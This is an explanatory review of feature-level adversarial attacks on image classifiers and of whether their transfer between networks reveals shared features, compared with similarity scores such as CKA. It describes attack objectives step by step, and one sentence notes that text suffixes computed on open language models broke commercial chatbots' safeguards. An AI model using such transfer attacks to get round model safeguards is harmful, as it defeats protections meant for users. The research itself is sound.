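# Feature disruption attacks as a test of how similar two neural networks are inside

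## What does it mean to compare two networks by disturbing their features?

A feature disruption attack is a small change to a neural network's input, computed to alter the activity inside the network and not only its final answer. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, built one, the Feature Disruptive Attack, that corrupts an image classifier's internal activity at every layer. Security researchers developed these attacks to make networks fail, but some also saw them as a way to compare networks. If a change computed on one network also disrupts a separately trained network, the two may represent the world in similar ways. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, presented their attack partly as a way to learn how different networks represent the same classes. Whether the comparison works depends on what the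 attack changed in each network and on what else could have caused those changes.

### One image and two classifiers

ResNet-50 (network A) and DenseNet-121 (network B) are image classifiers with different architectures. They were trained separately to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) computed attacks on A and then tried them on B, so A is the source model and B is the target model. Security papers often call the source a surrogate or whitebox model and the target a blackbox model.

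Each classifier is a chain of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers it computes are called activations, and the whole list for one image is that layer's representation of the image. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) studied Caffenet, an older classifier. Its input image consists of 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours), while FC7, a layer near the output, produces 4,096. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Many papers use "feature" for any activation, but in a claim that two networks share features, it has to mean a pattern of activations that responds to some property of the image, such as fur or a wheel.

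An adversarial example is an image with a small added perturbation that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change under a stated norm, usually the largest change to any single colour value. Inkawhich and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (written 16/255), and Sabour and colleagues mostly allowed up to 10. A larger budget makes attacks easier, so success rates from papers with different budgets are hard to compare directly.

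### Changing the input and changing the activations

A researcher can disturb a network's middle layers from outside, by altering the image, or from inside, by altering the activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, write the difference in one line of algebra. Let φ(x) be the representation of an image x, and let the network compute its score as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. An input perturbation δ gives

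w · φ(x + δ),

and an activation perturbation gives

w · (φ(x) + δ).

Feature disruption attacks belong to the first kind, even though the attacker uses a middle layer to compute them. The attacker searches for a δ that moves A's representation of the dog far from its original position, then feeds only the altered photograph to B. In an activation perturbation, the researcher leaves the photograph unchanged and adds a vector directly to one of B's layers, which must be the same size as the layer in A.

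A toy example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose network A has a layer of two units, one for fur and one for wheels. For the dog photograph, their activations are (3, 1) and the weights are (1, −1), so the score is 2. A positive score means "dog". Network B computes the same two quantities in the opposite order, so its activations are (1, 3), its weights are (−1, 1) and its score is also 2. The networks compute the same function, so any change to the photograph changes both scores equally. Adding the vector (−2, 1) to A's activations changes them to (1, 2) and lowers its score to −1, so A no longer classifies the photograph as a dog. Adding the same vector to B's activations changes them to (−1, 4) and raises its score to 5. The perturbation has opposite effects on the two networks even though their features are identical.

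Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two networks compute the same function and their representations differ by any invertible linear map, every input perturbation transfers perfectly, but an activation perturbation harms both networks equally only if the map satisfies a strict alignment condition. Activation perturbations therefore test whether two layers use the same coordinates, while input perturbations test whether two networks respond the same way to the same change in the pixels, which can happen even when their internal coordinates are quite different.

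The terms used in the literature obscure whether an attack perturbs the input or the activations. Gupta and colleagues reserve "representation-space attack" for activation perturbations. The "feature space perturbations" in the 2019 title of Inkawhich's group are changes to pixels, and so are the "feature adversaries" of Sabour and colleagues. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) uses "intermediate-level perturbation" for the shift in a layer's representation, φ(x + δ) − φ(x), that an input perturbation causes. The 2019 title only appears to contradict Gupta's finding that representation-space attacks mostly fail to transfer, since the two papers perturb different things.

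### A changed label and changed features

A perturbation computed on network A shows label transfer if it also changes network B's prediction, and feature transfer if it also changes B's intermediate activations. Most papers on transfer measure label transfer, usually by the fooling rate, which Ganeshan and colleagues define as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead takes only the adversarial examples that fooled the source and defines the rate as the percentage of those that also fool the target. If an attack on 100 images fools A on 80, and fools B on 40 of those 80 but none of the other 20, the fooling rate on B is 40% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

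Label transfer can occur with very little feature transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues ran 75,000 attacks from ResNet-50 (A) to DenseNet-121 (B), each trying to turn an image into a chosen wrong class. With TMIM, an attack that uses only the source model's output, B mislabelled 44.7% of the altered images but gave the chosen class in only 3.0% of cases. They also trained small auxiliary classifiers to estimate, from a layer's representation, the probability that the image belongs to a given class, and called the rise in that probability for the attack's chosen class "disruption". TMIM caused high disruption only in the last few layers of A, and very little in B.

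That measurement misses feature changes in other directions. If the attack's target is "tractor" and B's features drift towards "wolf", disruption towards "tractor" stays near zero although the features have moved. Some activations in B must have changed when its label did, since the label depends only on them. So the result supports only the narrower claim that B often changed its label without the features in its middle layers moving much towards the attack's target.

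Studies of single networks disagree about how much ordinary output-based attacks change internal features. Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed images from a deep layer of Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier, after such an attack. The reconstruction closely resembled the one from the clean image, which suggests that an attack can change the label while leaving much of the original content in the features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports instead that many adversarial images land far from real images of their original class in the last convolutional layer. Ganeshan's own measurements also show more change than the reconstructions suggest. Output-based attacks moved ResNet-152's representation just before the classification layer by a cosine distance of 0.37 to 0.60 (0 means the same direction), compared with 0.81 for the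 Feature Disruptive Attack. Ordinary attacks do move the features, but how far depends heavily on the attack and the layer.

Features can also change without a corresponding change in the label. In the toy case, raising both fur and wheels by one unit shifts the whole representation but leaves the score at 2. The separation is less complete in real classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at one middle layer of A, called Feature Distribution Attack and also abbreviated FDA. It disrupted the middle layers of both networks far more than TMIM did, but the disruption fell sharply in the last few layers. B made some error in 90.3% of cases but gave the chosen class in only 19.4%, so the change in its middle layers usually didn't produce the label it pointed to.

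### From a shared disturbance to shared features

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks transfer readily between similar models because the models share vulnerabilities. They use this to score the similarity of 69 ImageNet classifiers. But a similarity score relies on the converse claim, that models are similar if attacks transfer readily between them. Their score is also based only on labels. Feature disruption attacks rely on a more ambitious inference, that if a disturbance computed on network A also disturbs network B, then A and B share features. This inference requires four links.

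1. The perturbation moves B's activations. This can fail at once. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), an earlier paper from Inkawhich's group, found that disturbing the middle layers of VGG19, a plain and rather old convolutional network, did not much disturb the features of other models. An attack can hit features that matter only to its source.

2. The perturbation moves the features in B that correspond to the ones it moved in A. Sabour and colleagues altered images so that their representation in one network closely matched that of an unrelated "guide" image, making a car, say, look like a dog on the inside. The attacked networks gave the guide's label in 95% to 100% of cases. Other networks misclassified 54% of the same images on average, but usually not with the guide's label. Something went wrong in those networks, and it was probably not the same thing.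 Labels are only indirect evidence here, and a direct test needs some way of matching A's features with B's, for which a researcher might start from a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), a number from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same images.

3. B uses those features to reach its answer. A layer may carry information that later layers ignore, and movement there says little about how the network works. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) describes a suitable test. Run the clean image and the altered image through the network, swap a few channels (groups of activations from the same filter) of the altered run into the clean run, and measure how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the disturbance in those channels was idle.

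4. Generic fragility does not explain the effect. Two networks might both break under the same perturbation because networks of this type break easily, or because of the data on which both trained.

An experiment by Sabour and colleagues gives good reason to take the last possibility seriously. They repeated their attack on copies of Caffenet with random weights. At a budget of 10/255, the attack reduced the distance between the image's representation and the guide's at layer FC7 to 12% of its original value, both in the trained network and in networks with random orthonormal weights. With ordinary random weights, it reduced the distance to 26%. A small change to the pixels can therefore move a deep representation a long way even when the network has no learned features. However, they attacked each network separately, so the results do not show that one perturbation would have worked on several.

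In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took the average input of each of two classes and shifted examples along the difference between the averages. Computing this shift requires no source model, yet it fools linear classifiers and can fool more complex ones too. When an attack computed on A follows a direction like this, its success on B reflects the data at least as much as any internal similarity between A and B. But the paper also shows that fragility alone doesn't fully explain transfer. On a modified set of handwritten digits, linear and quadratic models were both vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the examples did not transfer between them. An attack that does transfer therefore carries some information about the pair, though it is harder to say what that information concerns.

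### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network compute, and they want to know whether findings about one network apply to others. Someone who spends months identifying a group of units in ResNet-50 that responds to fur would like to know whether DenseNet-121 has a counterpart. Such work would be far more useful if the universality hypothesis were true, meaning that networks trained separately on similar tasks learn the same features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) cites a 2015 paper in which Li and colleagues had already asked, in the subtitle, whether different networks learn the same representations. Transferring disturbances between networks would be a quick way to look for an answer, since it doesn't require matching units one by one, but it works only if all four links hold.

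For a system's defender, an attack is a problem as soon as it changes the output, whatever it does to the features. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first examining transfer, in 2014. The worry has changed little since then. An attacker who cannot see inside a system builds or downloads a substitute, attacks that, and sends the result to the real target. Gupta and colleagues point to text suffixes, computed on openly available language models, that broke the safeguards of commercial chatbots. The reason the output changed still matters for predicting which systems are vulnerable to the same attack. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that, if the internal representations of large models are converging, as some researchers argue, even perturbations made for one model's activations might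 come to work on many models.

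## How do attacks disturb the middle layers of a network?

An attacker can disturb a middle layer only by changing the pixels. The attacker chooses an objective, a number computed from the layer's activations that rises as the disturbance grows, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Gu and colleagues trace the approach to a 2018 attack by Zhou and colleagues, which added a term for the distance between the clean and altered features to an ordinary output-based objective. In 2019 and 2020, other groups defined the disturbance in quite different ways. The definition determines what a successful transfer can reveal about the second network.

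### The Feature Disruptive Attack

Output-based attacks leave traces of the original image in a network's features. Ganeshan and colleagues tried to remove these traces by weakening the activations that seem to support the network's current answer and strengthening the others.

1. Find the support set. Run the clean image through the network and stop at one layer. At each location in the image, the layer has one activation per channel. Take the mean across channels at that location (the spatial mean). The activations above it form the support set. Not every high activation really supports the prediction, but the researchers found the shortcut usable.
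2. Score the layer. Run the altered image through the network and compute L = log ‖activations outside the support set‖ − log ‖activations in the support set‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The clean image alone decides which activations belong to which group.
3. Add up the scores. The attack computes L after every non-linearity in the network and sums the results.
4. Change the pixels. Compute how the total responds to each pixel, move every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the total, and cut back any change that exceeds the budget. Repeat, usually five to twenty times.

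Suppose a layer has four activations at a single location, (4, 3, 1, 0). Their mean is 2, so the support set contains the 4 and the 3. As vectors, the support set has length 5 and the other two activations have length 1, so the score is log(1/5), or −1.61. Suppose also that the image has two pixels. Raising the first by one unit changes the activations by (−0.2, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1), and raising the second changes them by (+0.1, +0.2, −0.1, 0). The slope of the score is +0.144 for the first pixel and −0.140 for the second. The attack uses only the signs of these slopes, so it raises the first pixel by one unit and lowers the second by one. The activations become (3.7, 2.7, 1.2, 0.1) and the score rises to −1.34.

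If the layer kept responding the same way, eight such steps would produce (1.6, 0.6, 2.6, 0.8) and a score of +0.46. The third activation, weak at the start, would become the strongest. With a budget of 8, the attack would have to stop there. Doubling all four activations would leave the score unchanged, so the attack has to change the pattern of activity, not just its strength.

Some of the evidence that this works on the source model comes from feature inversion, a search for an image whose features match a given set. Inverting the later layers of VGG-16 after the Feature Disruptive Attack gave images with no recognisable traces of the original. However, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu note in *Supplementary for FDA* that many images can match the same deep features and that the search needs careful tuning.

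The cosine distances given earlier for ResNet-152, 0.81 for the Feature Disruptive Attack and at most 0.60 for output-based attacks, are averages over 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps. The gap was much smaller on Inception-V3, at 0.55 against 0.51. With a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, it disappeared on two networks. The Feature Disruptive Attack produced distances of 0.50 on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 0.85 on PNASNet, compared with 0.54 and 0.87 for an output-based attack that promotes the least likely class. However, cosine distance doesn't capture all of the damage. On ResNet-152 at the smaller budget, the Feature Disruptive Attack pushed the original label down to an average rank of 686 out of 1,000, compared with 307 for the least-likely-class attack.

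The attack's success depends on the threshold that defines the support set. The fooling rate on PNASNet fell from 99% to 73% when Ganeshan and colleagues replaced the spatial mean with the layer's median, and to 51% when they used the layer's variance. A single mean for the whole layer gave the same fooling rate as the spatial mean.

The supplement also tests transfer, at a budget of 16/255. Feature Disruptive Attacks computed on VGG-16 fooled Inception-V3 on 90.9% of images, compared with 68.1% for PGD (projected gradient descent on the output error). With ResNet-152 as the source, the rates were 56.6% and 32.5%. But MI-FGSM, the untargeted version of the TMIM attack, reached 90% and 61% on the same two tests, and it beat the Feature Disruptive Attack on PNASNet from both sources. MI-FGSM has the same output-based objective as PGD and differs mainly in its momentum, which carries part of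 each step's direction into the next. So a better search method improved transfer about as much as corrupting every layer of the source network.

The attack was far more effective against a network closely related to the one it was computed on. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-V3 and gave the altered images to Show-and-Tell, a program that writes captions. Show-and-Tell's developers had started its image network as a copy of the same Inception-V3. They then trained the copy for another two million steps. The attack lowered CIDEr, a score for caption quality, from 103.2 to 4.9, while output-based attacks left it between 47 and 50. Replacing the image with white noise gave a score of 2.8. The result shows that feature damage can survive a good deal of further training, but it is weak evidence about two networks that started from different random weights.

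### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, begin with an image x′ that some other attack has already altered. They treat the first attack's effect on a middle layer as a rough guide to what will harm other networks. If F(x) is the representation of the clean image at the chosen layer, the guide is the shift

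Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x).

The Intermediate Level Attack then looks for a new image x″, within the same budget, whose own shift Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x) has the largest possible dot product with Δ′. The dot product is larger when the new shift is longer and when its direction is closer to that of Δ′. If Δ′ is (−1, 0, 1, 0), a new shift of (−3, 0, 3, 0) scores 6, while (−2, −4, 2, 3) scores only 4 despite being longer. The attack can improve on Δ′ because the budget limits only the change to the pixels, and two perturbations of equal size in the image can have very different effects inside the network.

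Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of about 4/255. Twenty steps of an ordinary iterative attack on ResNet18 reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 45.8%. Replacing the last ten steps with the Intermediate Level Attack reduced it to 27.7%. The replacement made less difference when the first attack used momentum, with accuracy falling from 35.1% to 30.4%. A second version of the objective has separate terms for length and direction, with an adjustable weight. It lowered accuracy by roughly one more percentage point, but the best weight differed between target models.

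A successor, *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), disturbed the chosen layer even more than the original attack. It transferred better to other models but succeeded slightly less often on its source model. An attack can evidently transfer better by fitting the source model's output less closely.

### The Feature Distribution Attack

Inkawhich's group aimed at a particular destination. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, the attack relies on the same kind of auxiliary classifier that the group used to measure disruption. Each one covers a single layer and class, has two hidden layers of 200 units, and learns to distinguish the layer's representations of, say, fire trucks from its representations of everything else. The weights of the source model stay fixed throughout. The attacker then joins the lower part of the source model to the auxiliary classifier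 and adjusts the pixels to raise

p(chosen class | f(x + δ)) + η · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the layer's representation of the image. The first term asks that the features look like those of the chosen class. The second rewards distance from the starting point.

For attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the first term alone produced the chosen class in 18.1% of cases and both terms together in 30.9%, compared with 2.2% for TMIM. The second term had a large effect even though its weight η was only one millionth, probably because the attack rescales its gradients at every step. Once the auxiliary classifier's confidence is close to 100%, the first term's gradient nearly vanishes, and even a tiny second term can determine the direction of the step.

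Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, extended the attack to as many as five layers, weighted equally, and optionally added the source model's classification loss. The table gives their results for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Layers attacked | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| One middle layer | 90.3% | 19.4% |
| Five middle layers | 94.2% | 38.6% |
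| One middle layer and the output | 84.4% | 40.3% |
| Five middle layers and the output | 90.9% | 57.9% |

Adding the output term reduced the number of errors but made them much more specific. It also raised the probability of the chosen class in the last few layers of both networks, where the single-layer attack had lost most of its effect.

### Displacement, direction and class membership

These objectives differ in what must happen in the target model for an attack to transfer. For the Feature Disruptive Attack, the target's features only have to move away from their original pattern, in any direction. In the toy layer, the third activation could grow in one network and the fourth in another, and both would count as disrupted. Displacement is therefore weak evidence that two networks share features, especially since Sabour's experiments with random weights showed how easily deep representations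 move.

Displacement can still be very effective at changing labels. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* includes an attack that maximises only the relative distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ at one layer. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG19, it narrowly beat all the other untargeted attacks in the comparison, including an output-based one that also used momentum. The search method therefore cannot explain this advantage, though it might explain the Feature Disruptive Attack's.

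The Intermediate Level Attack also relies on a harmful direction in the source's layer corresponding to a harmful direction in the target. Huang and colleagues judged transfer by accuracy, which doesn't show whether the directions correspond. A researcher could check this without matching the two networks' coordinates, by passing x, x′ and x″ through the target and seeing whether x″ moves the target's features further in the direction that x′ moved them. If accuracy falls but the features move in an unrelated direction, x′ was a useful guide for another reason.

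Class membership is the most specific of these goals, short of targeting an individual neuron, and Inkawhich's group measured it in the target network with auxiliary classifiers trained on that network's layers. The largest average disruption in any target layer was around 80 percentage points with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the source, and around 40 with VGG19. The attacker never used the target's auxiliary classifiers, so the attack did not simply learn to fool them. But these classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs, and they may be confident about a representation that no real fire truck would produce. The measurement is therefore better evidence that the networks share a direction towards "fire truck" than that they share a set of fire-truck features.

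### Which layer transfers best

Huang's and Inkawhich's groups both varied the layer under attack and found that attacks on a middle layer usually transfer better than attacks on an early layer or the output. The table shows where the best layers are in each architecture. Its results for the Intermediate Level Attack are from runs that started from an ordinary iterative attack.

| Source model | Attack | Images | Best layer for transfer |
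|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Intermediate Level Attack | CIFAR-10 | End of the third of four block groups |
| SENet18 | Intermediate Level Attack | CIFAR-10 | End of the third of four block groups |
| DenseNet121 | Intermediate Level Attack | CIFAR-10 | Just after the third of four dense blocks |
| DenseNet-121 | Feature Distribution Attack | ImageNet | End of the third of four dense blocks |
| ResNet-50 | Feature Distribution Attack | ImageNet | Fifth of six blocks in the third of four groups |

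The agreement is close, given that the two attacks have different objectives and used different images. The best layer also depended mainly on the source model and hardly at all on the target. Huang and colleagues could choose it without looking at a target. They plotted how much attacking each layer enlarged the disturbance throughout the source model, then picked the latest layer whose plot still showed a clear peak.

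*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* suggests that the best layer for transfer marks the point where features stop being task-specific and become model-specific. On this reading, early layers build features suited to the data and the task, which any network trained on that task would need in some similar form. Later layers adapt those features to the particular network. If that is right, an attacker could find out how deep the shared features go by plotting transfer against layer depth.

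The early half of the curve fits this account reasonably well. Attacks on early layers caused many errors in the target but seldom produced the chosen class, which is expected if those layers had not yet formed the classes. The account of the later half is more doubtful. Inkawhich's group define the turning point by transfer success and then use it to explain transfer success, so the curve alone cannot confirm their reading. They also found, over 500 images, that the class probabilities from the auxiliary classifiers had little relation to the source model's output until about the best layer, then agreed with it increasingly. But layers near the output will resemble the output in any network. They are model-specific only if other networks compute something different there, and comparing a network with itself can't establish that. Computing a similarity score such as CKA between two networks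 at each depth would be a more direct test.

The group's later results also fit poorly with the idea that the last layers hold mostly model-specific features. If they did, adding the output to the objective should have hurt transfer, but it doubled the rate of chosen-class errors. Inkawhich and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on different data, with 15 broad classes each. The two networks shared ten classes but no images. Adding the output to the five-layer attack still raised the rate slightly, from 61.9% to 63.1%. When the source was instead trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes and the target on only 15, adding the output lowered the rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. The features in the last layers seem to depend on the set of labels at least as much as on the individual network.

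A single transition from shared to private features should also produce a single peak in attack strength, but GoogLeNet has two. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of Huang's paper, numbers GoogLeNet's layers from 0 to 12. Attacking layer 3 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 34.5%, but attacking layer 4 reduced it only to 43.6%. Attacks on later layers improved again, and those on layers 8 and 9 reduced accuracy to about 35%. Attacking layer 10 left accuracy at 55.4%, so the refined attack was weaker than the momentum attack it started from, which had reduced accuracy to 44.6%.

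Huang and colleagues explain why one layer works best without assuming that features become private to each network. They propose that, with depth, the first attack's shift comes closer to the direction that fools many networks at once, and the boundary between classes becomes straighter, which suits an objective based on a dot product. They suggest that in the last few layers, however, the source network's boundary is straighter than the one most networks would agree on, so the attack fits the source too closely. To test this last point, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18 and found that the attack's performance fell more slowly in the late layers when a non-linearity followed each added layer. They also replaced the first attack with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks. This helped most in the early layers, as their explanation predicts.

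This explanation applies most directly to their own attack, since the Feature Distribution Attack uses non-linear classifiers and has no guide. The two accounts also overlap, because a boundary peculiar to the source model is one kind of model-specific property. But Huang's experiments show that an attack's success can rise and fall with depth for geometric reasons. A peak in the transfer curve is therefore a poor measure of where shared features end, though it is still a good layer to attack.

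### What later attacks changed

The results from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest as attack records. Later designers focused on choosing which activations to disturb. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier attacks tended to overfit the source model because they distorted features indiscriminately, and the Feature Disruptive Attack still judged importance by mean activation. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (2021) averages gradients to estimate which features matter most to the decision, and disrupts those. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (2022) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output, positively or negatively, and weights the disturbance accordingly. These attacks are better suited to finding features that a network uses, but they estimate importance on the source model, so a researcher would still have to check whether the target relies on the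 same features.

Other methods change the features while the attack is being computed. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) describes one that mixes the features of clean and altered images, and another that makes the high-level features more varied. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes mixing in features from other, unaltered images as a strong guard against overfitting to the source network.

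Later work also revised the comparison with output-based attacks. Inkawhich's group gave every attack in their main ImageNet comparisons ten steps. According to Gu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that such short runs make targeted output-based attacks look much weaker than they are. These attacks transferred far better with enough steps and a simpler objective that just raises the chosen class's score. The 2.2% for TMIM therefore understates what an attacker can achieve from the output alone. Even so, the 2026 review finds that attacks on intermediate representations consistently outperform attacks on the output scores when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The review suggests this is because different architectures share more semantic information in their intermediate features, which is close to what Inkawhich's group proposed in 2020. The ranking fits that explanation,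 but targeting a middle layer can also help an attack in the ways Huang and colleagues describe.

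## What can a similarity score detect, and what can a transferred attack detect?

A researcher can also compare two networks without attacking them by computing a similarity score from their activations on the same ordinary images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most popular of these scores. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses it to compare convolutional networks in a study of attacks. CKA and attack transfer measure different properties, as a simple case shows, so neither can replace the other.

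### How CKA compares two layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA, an older statistical index, to neural networks. Suppose networks A and B both process the same n images. Put A's activations in a table X, with one row per image and one column per unit, and B's in a table Y. Subtract its mean from every column. Linear CKA is then

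CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The two layers can have different numbers of units.

XXᵀ is an n by n table of dot products between A's representations of every pair of images, and YYᵀ is the same table for B. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is high when A and B place the same pairs of images close together.

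Suppose A and B each have a layer with a single unit, and both are shown a dog, a wolf and a truck. A's centred activations are (1, 1, −2), which group the dog with the wolf, while B's are (2, −1, −1), which group the wolf with the truck. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. Both lists have a squared length of 6 and their dot product is 3, so CKA is 3² / (6 · 6), or 0.25.

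Rotating a layer's representations or reordering its units leaves every dot product unchanged, so neither affects CKA. The fur-and-wheels networks described earlier therefore have a CKA of 1, although adding the same vector to their activations had opposite effects. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA either. Multiplying all the activations by 5, for example, multiplies every dot product by 25, which leaves the cosine the same. But multiplying only the fur unit by 5 gives fur 25 times its old weight in the dot products and leaves the weight of wheels unchanged, so the relative sizes of the dot products change. A large stretch of this kind can lower CKA a great deal, though *POUR* (2025) proves that a slight one lowers it only slightly.

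Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons to count such a stretch as a difference, even though the next layer can cancel it by dividing its weights for fur by 5. First, a theorem shows that any score ignoring every invertible linear map comes out the same for all pairs of layers once the layers have at least as many units as there are images. With that many units, a linear map can generally turn any arrangement of the images into any other. Second, experiments show that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the representations vary most), which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information.

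They also tested the scores by training ten copies of a small network from different random weights and using each score to find, for each layer, the most similar layer in another copy. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best method based on canonical correlations, which mostly discount scale.

Gupta proves that input perturbations transfer perfectly between networks with the same function, even if their representations differ by any invertible linear map. CKA is guaranteed to be 1 only if that map is a rotation with uniform scaling. Two networks can therefore be equally vulnerable to every attack on their labels and still have a low CKA.

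### Three other comparisons

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one table closest to the other, and the remaining distance, ‖XQ − Y‖, measures their dissimilarity. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* first scales both tables to length 1, then subtracts half the distance from 1 to get a score. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The lowest possible score is about 0.29, because some rotation or reflection can always bring two tables of length 1 within √2 of each other.

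Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity is more local than CKA. For each image, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of images on both lists by the number on either list. If k is 10 and the lists share six images, the result is 6/14, or 0.43. The final score is the average over all images. Moving a whole cluster of images far away would greatly change CKA but might leave most neighbours unchanged.

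Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher joins the lower layers of A to the upper layers of B, trains only a small connecting layer (often a linear one) between them, and measures the combined network's accuracy. Stitching doesn't detect differences in how the representations are stretched if the connecting layer can undo them. A flexible connecting layer may also do some of the computation itself, which would make the networks look more compatible than they are.

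### Where CKA misleads

CKA can fall almost to zero because of a change that has no effect on what the network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with an altered copy of itself. They kept a fraction ρ of the images in place and moved the representations of all the others a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

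[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (m² / q) · √D,

where m is the length of the mean representation of the unmoved images, q is the mean squared length of all the representations, and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. The next layer can ignore the move entirely if its weights are orthogonal to the direction.

A single outlier can bring CKA close to 0. After centring, moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 has the same effect as moving the other 9,999 the opposite way, so ρ is 1/10,000. If the outlier originally had a typical length and D is 100, the limit of CKA is about 0.001. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of whole classes away from the boundaries that separated them. CKA fell towards 0, although one linear classifier could still label over 90% of both the original and the shifted representations correctly. Moving a single image's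 representation also lowered CKA, but it had to move much further.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. Raising all the scores reduced accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and lowering them all reduced it by 0.5 percentage points. In one version, the scores formed a picture of a Christmas tree when plotted. The researchers accept that such deliberate changes may never arise in many applications. But in a network trained to raise its scores, they found that training had displaced part of a single class, much as in their theorem, although they had not trained the network to do this.

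A few images can dominate CKA without any manipulation. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studies very deep or wide networks in which many consecutive layers have a CKA close to 1 with each other. It traces these high scores to a small group of images that produce exceptionally large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. The high scores disappeared when the researchers left out the most dominant 10% of images, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. Dominant images can therefore make layers of one network look almost identical, and can also make two separately trained networks look more different than they are on most images.

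CKA's dependence on the largest components explains much of this. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect on CKA of disturbing one principal component grows with the square of that component's variance, while the effect on a score closely related to Procrustes grows only in proportion to the variance. In an artificial example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the largest component reduced CKA with the original to 0.273 and a Procrustes score to 0.389. By the same formula, removing everything except the largest component would leave CKA at about 0.96. Yet small components can hold useful information. According to Davari and colleagues, Ding and colleagues found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that CKA hardly responded to the loss of low-variance components, even when the loss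 made the layer much less useful to a simple classifier. The 2021 paper recommends Procrustes. To limit the effect of outliers, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes scores based on the order of distances. The damage outliers can do to these scores depends only on the share of outliers, not on how far away they lie.

CKA can also be high because the two networks received the same images. Images with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in early layers, whatever the weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained ResNet-18 and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues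 corrected for the similarity between the images by subtracting from each network's table of dot products the part that can be predicted from the same table for the pixels. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

The demonstration used only 20 images, and small samples inflate CKA. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows (images) and p columns (units), CKA is about p / (n + p), which is 0.90 for 1,000 images and 9,000 units. This bias may have raised both uncorrected scores. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points to a debiased estimator for layers with more units than images.

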